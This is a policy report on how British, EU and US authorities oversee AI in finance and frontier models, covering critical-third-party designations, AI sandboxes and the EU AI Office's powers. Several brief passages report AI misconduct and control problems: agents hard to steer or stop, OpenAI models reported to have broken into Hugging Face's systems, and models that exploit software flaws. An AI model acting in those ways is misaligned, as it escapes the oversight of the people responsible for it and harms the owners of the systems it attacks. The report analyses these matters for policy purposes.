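AI should be easier to oversee in finance than in most sectors, because financial regulators have wide powers, experienced supervisors and long practice with sandboxes. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, concluded that they weren't doing enough about AI. It said their "wait-and-see" approach left consumers and the financial system exposed to serious harm.

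The Committee received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog. Witnesses worried that customers couldn't find out why an algorithm had refused them credit or insurance, that finely tailored products would exclude the most disadvantaged people, and that AI search tools would give misleading financial advice. They also described risks to the whole financial system, including cyberattacks, dependence on foreign suppliers, and trading programs that all sell at once.

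The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, told the Committee that existing rules gave enough protection. They described their approach as reactive, meaning that they dealt with the effects of AI when problems occurred. The FCA also pointed to its sandbox and its AI live testing service, but the Committee noted that these reached only a small group of firms.

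The Committee stressed that more than 75% of financial services firms were using AI. The figure comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which put the share at 75%, up from 58% two years earlier. That share includes firms using any kind of machine learning. Foundation models, the large models that underlie most general-purpose AI, made up only 17% of uses. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that AI is common in finance than that firms depend on general-purpose models.

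The Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The Committee also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

### The replies, and the wait for guidance

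The three authorities replied in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Treasury said that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of their technology, and that ministers expected to make their first designations that year. The Bank rejected the "wait-and-see" description, citing its 2023 principles on models, the PRA's decision to make AI a priority for supervision in 2026, and research into whether AI agents might trade in herds. The FCA pointed to its contacts with industry, the Supercharged Sandbox and the Mills Review.

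Much of this activity was real, but some of it was gathering more information, which doesn't address the complaint that regulators had been slow to act on what they already knew. Firms wanted to know what would count as compliance.

Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) reported that on 14 May the FCA reopened its AI Input Zone, an online platform for comments, to collect views on good and poor practice. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the guidance as still in development. Specific examples of good practice could help firms a great deal, but a collection of examples is narrower than what the Committee requested. A lender whose product resembles none of them would still have to guess.

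The newest survey by the Bank and the FCA shows why the question about senior managers is hard. Firms bought 53% of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). According to a Chinese account of the Financial Times' coverage, only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances (凤凰网, 2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*). About 100 firms completed the survey, so even if they were a random sample, the true share that understood the systems could be between about 16% and 32%. Firms also assessed their own understanding.

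Suppose a lender's executive accepts a certificate that a supplier's model treats applicants fairly, and the model turns out to reject self-employed people without good reason. The FCA can hold the executive responsible under existing rules, as it told the Committee. But an executive who doesn't know in advance whether the FCA would consider it reasonable to rely on the certificate, or what checks it expects, may do too few checks or avoid a useful product altogether.

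### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

A law passed in 2023 lets the Treasury bring a supplier under the financial authorities' direct oversight if its failure could endanger the financial system. The process usually begins with a recommendation from one of the authorities. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, the Treasury writes to the supplier if it sees merit in the recommendation. The supplier then has three months to make its case, after which the Treasury has up to three months to decide. The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are material, because stricter rules apply to those.

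The Treasury took a long time to make its first designation under the regime. The detailed rules came into effect in January 2025, and a large cloud outage disrupted many financial firms that October, but the Treasury had still made no designations when the Committee reported. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how much the industry depends on a few suppliers.

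The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can now require these companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves, and report incidents in stages to regulators and to the firms affected. The regulators can also order a review by an outside expert, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026). These powers give regulators information that no single bank could demand and spare dozens of banks from separately asking Amazon the same questions.

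In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment technology, market data and payments. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists all nine designated firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but the Treasury designated them as suppliers of cloud services, and oversight covers only particular services they provide to the financial sector.

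The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designation isn't authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of the services. The regime is therefore much better suited to outages than to wrong answers from a model. If a cloud company's data centre fails and ten banks lose their payment systems, regulators can demand a report and a plan to prevent a repeat. But a service may still look resilient when its model stays online and starts to misstate withdrawal penalties. A serious enough fault might count as an incident, but regulators can't use the regime to approve a model's general behaviour or decide when a developer may release it.

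There is a reasonable case for not designating OpenAI and Anthropic yet. If a bank's chatbot fails, staff can help customers instead, but a failure in its payments may cause trouble for other banks within hours. The case weakens as banks come to depend on models for tasks that staff can no longer take over quickly. The Treasury can designate more suppliers at any time, although it expects the total to stay small. Because designation can take six months, it would be better to start before such dependence becomes critical.

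The authorities also have to pay for the extra work. In November they asked for views, due by 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of overseeing these suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank still needs a plan for a designated cloud company's failure.

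### Models that find software flaws

In 2026 frontier models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry financial authorities. On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, much faster, at greater scale and at lower cost.

An attacker might use such a model to search a bank's old software and find hundreds of weaknesses in a few days. The bank's engineers would have to decide which weaknesses mattered and fix those before anyone exploited them, but a rushed fix can bring down a payment system. In the joint statement, the authorities told firms to prepare to make many fixes quickly, with automation where appropriate, while managing this risk. They also told firms to check open-source software and suppliers, limit what an intruder could reach, replace unsupported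 systems, and make sure directors understood the danger.

The FCA notes that the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations. Relying on existing rules can be read as a strength of the British approach, because the authorities could act at once under general rules on resilience, without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model. But banks already had these duties, so a bank that had neglected its defences for years received a clearer warning but no new obligation.

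In July the Bank set up a forum where financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence. They discuss attacks and how banks can use the models for defence. Firms without access to the newest models might benefit most from this information, so the forum's usefulness depends largely on how widely it shares it.

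By November, 88% of firms in the survey expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank announced that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include a frontier AI scenario. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to an incident and restore their services. The Bank also scheduled a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents of this kind. The Bank, PRA and FCA are consulting until February on cyber guidance, which again clarifies existing rules without adding new ones.

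The Bank of England has agreed to one kind of AI stress test but hasn't run it yet. It has moved more slowly on the danger that AI traders could turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November that AI agents reacting to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank is studying this risk with simulations.

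The order of priorities seems right. In the survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within a year. Attackers don't have to wait for banks to adopt AI. Still, a test of market behaviour would be most useful before agents trade widely, while firms can still easily change how they use them.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to make AI agents pursue the goals people intend and to stop them when they don't. As with cyberattacks, the Bank can prepare the financial system for such failures but can't make developers prevent them.

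### The frontier AI law that never arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it said in that July's King's Speech that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but no bill followed. In 2026 the government was instead planning to give regulators a stronger duty to promote growth.

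Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single independent oversight body. The committee argued that existing law was fragmented and poorly suited to risks that pass along the chain from developer to deployer. OpenAI separately backed binding British requirements for the few developers of the most capable models.

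A government spokesperson then conceded, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government did not announce a bill and said any new measures would rest on evidence and address identified risks. This leaves unclear what evidence would be enough. If the government waits for an incident to prove that regulators lack a power, they will not have that power in time to deal with the incident.

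Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a different reason for not legislating. He told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

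John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and it may train on material it owns or has licensed. A bigger weakness in Narayan's argument is that British people mostly use models trained in other countries, so a shortage of British data centres doesn't protect a British hospital that uses a model trained in America. When the picture library Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

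### Reynolds's case against a British law

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on the BBC that Britain depends on the most advanced American AI systems, so a law that made developers unwilling to offer them in Britain could do more harm than good. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he worried Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models".

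Losing access to capable models could affect safety as well as growth. British banks need them to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gets early access to American tools by cooperating with their developers. Officials fear that the institute could lose that access if Britain creates a new regulator.

Reynolds also doubted that any one country could pass an effective law. He described AI development as largely a contest between the United States and China, and thought that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He said that making the risks disappear was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and defended oversight by sector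 (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

His argument is most convincing for dangers that arise before a sale. If an American developer loses control of a model in its own laboratory, a British law on products sold in Britain may never apply. If the developer has to wait months for British approval, it could launch elsewhere first. Britain is a smaller market than the EU and has less bargaining power.

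### What his critics say

The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain can refuse an unsafe medical device made in a foreign factory it doesn't control, and it could likewise attach conditions to the sale of a model wherever the developer trained it. Companies that wanted British customers would have to decide whether the conditions were worth meeting.

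Recent experience supports Byrne more than Reynolds allowed. Britain's law on critical third parties applies to some of the world's largest technology companies. In statements published with the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, Amazon's cloud business said it would comply with all applicable regulations, and Microsoft said it was fully committed to complying. X changed its Grok account within days of Ofcom's first contact. Many leading developers also operate in the EU, which, unlike Britain, has an AI law. OpenAI supports binding British rules, which makes it harder to argue that any such rules would drive developers away, though a company may prefer rules that it already meets and its competitors don't.

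None of these examples is quite the same as testing before release. Cloud companies could accept oversight without delaying a product, and the EU has more customers to offer than Britain. But the examples suggest that the risk of losing access depends heavily on what a law requires. A duty to report serious incidents, or to tell British deployers when a model changes, would be a small burden on a developer and need not delay a launch. Reynolds's objection is much weaker against such a duty than against a licence, and a reporting duty would give sector regulators information they can't now demand.

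Others think voluntary arrangements have already failed to keep up with the danger. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called days earlier for testing before release to become the norm. Her call doesn't necessarily imply a British law, but any developer could refuse the voluntary testing that Reynolds prefers. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, argued on the same BBC programme that AI training should pause. Britain could not achieve a pause alone, but Parliament could make the changes that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants, including duties on companies along the supply chain.

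International rules would address Reynolds's objection about acting alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to work towards a global code. Until countries agree on one, the AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute can report such a result to the company and to ministers but has no legal power to delay a release.

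## Can the new AI sandboxes test a general-purpose model?

Britain's AI Security Institute can examine frontier models only while their developers cooperate. Sandboxes might give governments another way to examine these models, because firms accept supervision in exchange for guidance, relaxed rules or protection from fines. But governments are designing their new AI sandboxes for products, so a general-purpose model usually enters one only as part of a chatbot or some other tool. The model's developer has little reason to apply, because these sandboxes relax few rules that bind developers.

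### How an EU sandbox protects a company from fines

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU's AI Act set out how its sandboxes work. Any company that develops an AI system, or plans to, may apply if it meets the entry criteria, either alone or with a customer. For example, a start-up building software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, could apply with an employer. The authority must answer within three months, and small companies normally take part free, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

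The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the aims, methods and length of the trial. The trial takes place before the product goes on sale and may include tests on real users. The Act sets no maximum length, and the authority can extend the trial. If the trial reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. If it can't, the authority can suspend or end the trial.

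A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the AI Act. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu) extends this protection to other laws, such as data protection law, only where the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to other people, so an applicant whom the software unlawfully rejected during a test could still sue.

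The authority waives fines here, but the company must still meet the AI Act's requirements. The Act mostly exempts laboratory testing before launch, so no authority could have fined the company for that anyway. The protection from fines matters mainly when the company tests its software on real people.

For many companies the exit report may be worth more. In it, the authority describes what happened in the trial and what was learned, and the bodies that later check the product must take the report "positively into account" to speed up their checks. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. Authorities must publish their annual reports on incidents and lessons, or at least abstracts of them. A bank supervisor in another country could therefore read a summary of a fault without learning which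 model caused it.

Article 59 does relax data protection law's limits on reusing personal data that was collected for another purpose. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse such data to build and test AI for certain public purposes, including health care, public safety, transport and energy. The developer has to show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, keep the data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards. A hospital could use this exception to train a cancer detector on old scans. A developer that wanted personal data to train a general-purpose model would probably not qualify, because the model's uses would not be limited to those public purposes.

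### A year's delay

Every EU country originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published nine days before that deadline and moved it to 2 August 2027. Countries can share a sandbox or join an existing one.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months before the first of these duties apply. If the authority takes three months to answer an application, the company will have one month left for the trial.

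Few countries were ready for the old deadline. In August 2025, only Spain had a working AI sandbox and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to a count by Deirdre Ahern cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission was also late. It published its draft of the common rules in December 2025 and had not adopted them by April 2026, so governments had to design their sandboxes and hire staff without knowing the final rules.

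Marcelin also warns that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. The AI Act makes this more tempting, because its common rules must give participation in any country's sandbox the same legal effects across the EU.

### What Spain's pilot produced

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. The decree that established it also allowed providers of general-purpose systems and foundation models to apply, but the products in the pilot were ones whose risk came from a particular use.

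In December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act. According to Marcelin, they grew out of the pilot. They are the most concrete product of an AI Act sandbox so far, and companies that didn't take part can use them too. They don't show whether the 12 systems became safer or reached customers sooner.

### An optional sandbox in Brussels

The Omnibus allows but does not require the Commission's AI Office to open its own sandbox. The sandbox would cover the AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. These include systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

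The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices and other products under EU safety law, systems for critical infrastructure, and some systems that financial institutions provide. One model could therefore come under several supervisors. The AI Office would supervise the developer's chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a diagnostic device the developer built on the same model. A national authority would also supervise a bank's advice tool built on it, because the bank and the developer are separate companies.

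Of the new schemes, this one would come closest to testing a general-purpose model, because the AI Office would be dealing with the company that trained it. But the law still admits only AI systems, not models by themselves. A chatbot, for example, is a system made up of a model, hidden instructions, filters and an interface. If testers ask it how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because companies that buy access to the model may not get the filter.

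Small and medium-sized companies would also have priority. That makes sense for a scheme that helps firms understand the law, but it means the developers of the most capable models would come last.

### The Council's recommendation

In December 2026, EU governments agreed on principles for sandboxes in every field, based on a Commission proposal from September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. According to The Brussels Times, the agreed version allows a sandbox to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. However, the principles are a non-binding recommendation, so they don't give any authority the power to waive the AI Act.

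The recommendation encourages countries to run sandboxes together and to agree beforehand how their authorities will divide responsibility. Financial authorities had trouble with this in their joint scheme, which received 38 applications and produced two live tests. The recommendation also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages governments to write joint guidance on evaluation. This may be its most useful part, because researchers could compare sandboxes if countries recorded the same facts about each trial, including the model and version.

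### Britain's AI Growth Lab

DSIT wants the AI Growth Lab to suspend rules as well as explain them. Parliament would first pass a law giving ministers the power to create sandboxes. Ministers would then use secondary legislation to set one up for a particular innovation, such as AI agents in professional services, and list the rules it could relax. Each company would receive a licence with its own safeguards, limits and monitoring. The Lab could stop a pilot at any time, and customers would keep their usual rights to compensation. DSIT's predictions of 6.6 times more investment and 40% faster launches rest on weak evidence.

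The law would also name "red lines", rules that the Lab could never relax. DSIT proposes that these include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Yet DSIT also suggests that the Lab could try relaxing a requirement in British medical radiation rules that a registered professional take legal responsibility for each X-ray and its interpretation. Under that requirement, AI can draft a report but can't issue one alone. The rules exist to protect patients, and most people would call them safety provisions. Either the Lab can't run the radiology pilot, or the red line on safety covers less than patients might assume. Parliament should settle this before any pilot begins.

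DSIT set out two ways to run the Lab. In one, central government would supervise every pilot, with sector regulators on an oversight committee and information from the AI Security Institute. In the other, each sandbox would have a lead regulator, joined by others when a product crossed sectors. DSIT expects the central version to suit products that many sectors can use. It probably would, because one team could see how the same model worked in a bank and a clinic. But the supervisor would be a government that created the Lab to promote growth. A medical regulator would have more reason to worry about patients but would know little about the model's use in banking.

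Global AI developers could apply alongside start-ups and large British companies, but DSIT's examples concern planning decisions, radiology and delivery robots. A radiology pilot could show whether software reads scans well enough to work without a doctor, but it would reveal little about how the underlying model behaves in other uses.

The government chose to start with an advisory scheme in legal services, which needs no new powers. The power to relax rules depends on the Regulating for Growth Bill. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, promised in September 2026 that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. The Treasury suggested using them for new medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous ships. Until Parliament grants the powers, the Lab can't test what happens when a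 rule is suspended.

On the same day, the government told ministers that public consultations are not always required. Skipping one may do little harm when a sandbox lets a small robot use the pavement, but it would matter more if ministers suspended a rule that protects patients, who might have had no chance to object.

### Federal waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a similar scheme for American federal regulations. A company would apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and name the regulation that hindered it. It would also describe its product's benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and its plan to reduce those risks.

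The White House office would send the application to the agency that enforces the regulation. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with a possible extension, and the office could treat silence as consent. A company could appeal a denial to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and would remain liable to people it injured.

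Supporters argue that agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined software doing the work, and that companies can't wait years for agencies to revise them. Cruz has stressed that participants would still have to obey all other laws. A single place to apply would also help a company whose product falls under several agencies, since each agency might otherwise wait for the others to act. Because the office would report to Congress on the waivers, legislators might learn which rules are no longer useful.

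The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The deadline and the appeal give this charge some force. An agency with too few engineers could lose control of a rule by answering late. If an agency refused because a product was dangerous, an office that knew less about the subject could reverse the decision. Ten years is also a long time for a trial, and most AI products would change beyond recognition before it ended.

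The bill offers much less to a frontier developer than to its customers. Few federal regulations govern how a developer trains or tests a model, so there is little to waive. A company that uses the model to diagnose disease or approve loans faces many more. A waiver for such a company would let the agency ask how its product performed, but it would give the agency no new authority over a developer that hadn't applied.

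### Utah's agreements

Utah already runs a smaller AI sandbox. A 2024 state law set up its AI office, which negotiates a separate agreement with each company. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and money to run a test, that consumers stand to benefit, and that they can monitor the risks and keep the test suitably small. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reports that officials use the tests to study where the state might need more regulation.

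The office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company with a mental health chatbot that schools could offer to teenagers. The agreement gave ElizaChat time to correct certain violations before the state imposed any penalty. The office later approved the prescription trial that the state's medical board wants stopped.

Its most visible result is the state's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which followed the office's study of the subject. The law requires these chatbots to tell users that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. These protections are sensible, but to show how teenagers fared with a chatbot, the office would need to publish how often the chatbot missed signs of a crisis and how often it sent a teenager to a human counsellor.

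If an app maker rents its model from another company, the office could require the app maker to report every change of model and repeat its tests. This would make the agreement more useful without a new law.

### Testing without waivers in Singapore

Singapore's media and technology authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The sandbox does not relax any rules. It followed a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The testers examined applications in the setting where people would use them, such as a hospital or a bank.

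The pilot's organisers advised testers to choose tests that fit the particular use, since general benchmarks often miss what matters there. They also recommended checking the steps inside an application. For example, if a tool answers customers by finding a document and summarising it, testers need to know whether a wrong answer arose because the tool found the wrong document or summarised the right one incorrectly. They can often find this out without access to the model's internal workings.

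A developer can find these tests useful even if it isn't breaking a rule or worried about breaking one, so Singapore can attract companies that would gain nothing from a waiver. It also avoids having officials defend an exemption they granted. But participation is voluntary, so a company that disliked its results could leave without fixing the fault, unless some other law or an unhappy customer made it act.

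### If a frontier developer applied to all of them

A hypothetical developer is about to launch a new model. It will use the model in its own chatbot and coding agent, and sell access to banks, clinics and phone companies. It plans to update the model every month. Its engineers have already spent three months using a version without the public safeguards.

| Scheme | Who would examine it | What they could examine | For how long |
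|---|---|---|---|
| National EU sandbox | The national AI authority, with other regulators where relevant | A product under national supervision, such as a diagnostic device | As agreed in the plan, with extensions |
| AI Office sandbox, if it opens | The AI Office, with national authorities where relevant | The developer's chatbot or coding agent before launch | As agreed in the plan, with extensions |
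| AI Growth Lab, once it has powers | Central government or a lead regulator | A product that a British rule holds back | A limited period, not yet fixed |
| SANDBOX Act, if Congress passes it | The White House office and the agencies concerned | A product covered by a federal waiver | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Utah | The state's AI office | A product covered by an agreement | Up to two years |
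| Singapore | Specialist testers | An application in its intended setting | The length of the agreed tests |

The AI Office would get the best view of the model. It could take up to three months to accept the application, and by then the developer would have updated the model three times. Testers could then ask the chatbot thousands of questions in several languages. They could also test the model without its filters, but only if the developer agreed to this in the sandbox plan. If it refused, the AI Office would have to rely on its separate power to demand access to frontier models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates these models has 36 staff. Any of them helping in a sandbox would be unavailable for those evaluations.

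In Britain, the developer would first have to find a rule for the sandbox to relax. A general chatbot needs no licence, so the developer might apply to offer personal investment advice. DSIT points out that financial advisers must explain their recommendations and that complex models often can't meet this standard. But the requirement protects consumers, so a red line might rule out the pilot. If the pilot went ahead, supervisors could compare the chatbot's advice with a human adviser's, but they would have no reason to look at the coding agent.

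An American waiver would similarly limit what a regulator examines. If the developer sought one for a health version of its chatbot, the Food and Drug Administration could ask for evidence about medical answers. Utah's office could do the same for a service offered under state law. The developer would release 24 updates over a two-year agreement, and the office might test only the first one thoroughly. Singapore's testers could find, as an earlier pilot there did, that the chatbot leaked private data in one language, and leave the developer to fix it.

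Even if all six applications were approved, nobody would check what the engineers do with the version that lacks safeguards, or watch for the same error across the banks, clinics and phone companies that bought access to the model. Rare harms would probably go undetected too, because most of the trials would be too small to reveal them. The six teams would each write about a different product, and no rule would require them to combine their findings.

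Better sandbox terms could fix some of this. A plan could name the exact version of the model, give testers access to it with and without filters, require notice of updates, and let the authority share its findings with every regulator that oversees firms using the model. A developer would want something valuable in return for that much access. In the EU, where developers have legal duties for their models, the AI Office could offer guidance on meeting those duties. Britain imposes no such duties, so its regulators would have very little to offer.

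## Would a central AI regulator do better?

To examine a frontier model, a regulator needs either an incentive to offer its developer or the power to compel access. The EU's AI Office gained that power in August 2026, and the same summer the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models. Early evidence favours having a central body oversee models while sector regulators oversee their uses. It also shows that central power over models can be exercised in secret and be open to political abuse, and that central and sector regulators have few ways to work together yet.

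### Three ways to divide the work

Britain's Business Secretary and the FCA's Mills Review both defend oversight by sector. The best argument for relying on it alone is that a new AI agency would have to hire experts in each field away from the existing regulators or build that expertise from scratch. The agency would also probably spend its first years writing rules.

Others want one central body, which at its broadest would oversee both models and the products built on them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single independent body. In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

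Supporters of a central regulator argue that it could bring together the few engineers who understand frontier models. Fifty of them in one office could study a model in depth, but three at each of 16 regulators probably couldn't. The office would also see when the same fault appeared in both banks and clinics, and it would be responsible for dangers that don't belong to any one industry. Governments often create safety agencies only after a disaster. Congress set up the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. People who want to regulate AI before a disaster doubt that society could recover as easily from one caused by AI more capable than humans.

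The EU combines the two approaches. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of their developers' own products, while national authorities supervise most other uses. In American medicine, similarly, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, and state medical boards oversee the doctors who prescribe it. Neither needs the resources or knowledge to do the other's job. Under the same division for AI, a developer would have to correct a model that invents drug doses, and a hospital would have to stop tired staff from accepting the model's notes without reading them.

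### What the EU's AI Office can do

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect then. The Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to correct a breach or take a model off the market, and impose fines.

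The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a model.

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. This gives the Office authority over dangers that belong to no sector, such as the use of a model to develop biological weapons.

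Developers must also give documents to companies that build products on their models. The documents describe the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer forbids, how to connect the model to other software, how much text it can handle at once, and where the training data came from. The documents must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and developers must keep the documents up to date. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

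A bank that builds its own advice tool on a model is entitled to these documents, but a clinic that buys a finished note-taking tool isn't and depends on what the toolmaker passes on. The documents also don't have to include error rates for particular tasks, so after a faulty update the bank could have a complete set and still not know that the model now misstates withdrawal penalties more often.

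Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler says the Office had been very cooperative but now expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Jordan Mills, who dates the requests to 1 September, says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

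These requests are the main enforcement reported so far. They can quickly show that a developer has no plan for reducing risks, but finding out whether a plan works requires testing, and the Office has only about one evaluator for each company that received a request.

The Office has also opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that think a developer's documents or security fall short. The last channel could bring it useful reports from firms that sector regulators already oversee. National authorities are less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

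The Office can also miss events inside a developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act's coverage of internal models is unclear, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to the Office.

### Two withdrawn models in America

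The US government gained similar influence over frontier models without a new law. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing such models. Developers would give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

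An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, Lawfare reported. The order put security agencies in charge of the reviews instead of the civilian standards office that had tested frontier models until then. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, had been public for only three days. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because a public service can't easily check its users' nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

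At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

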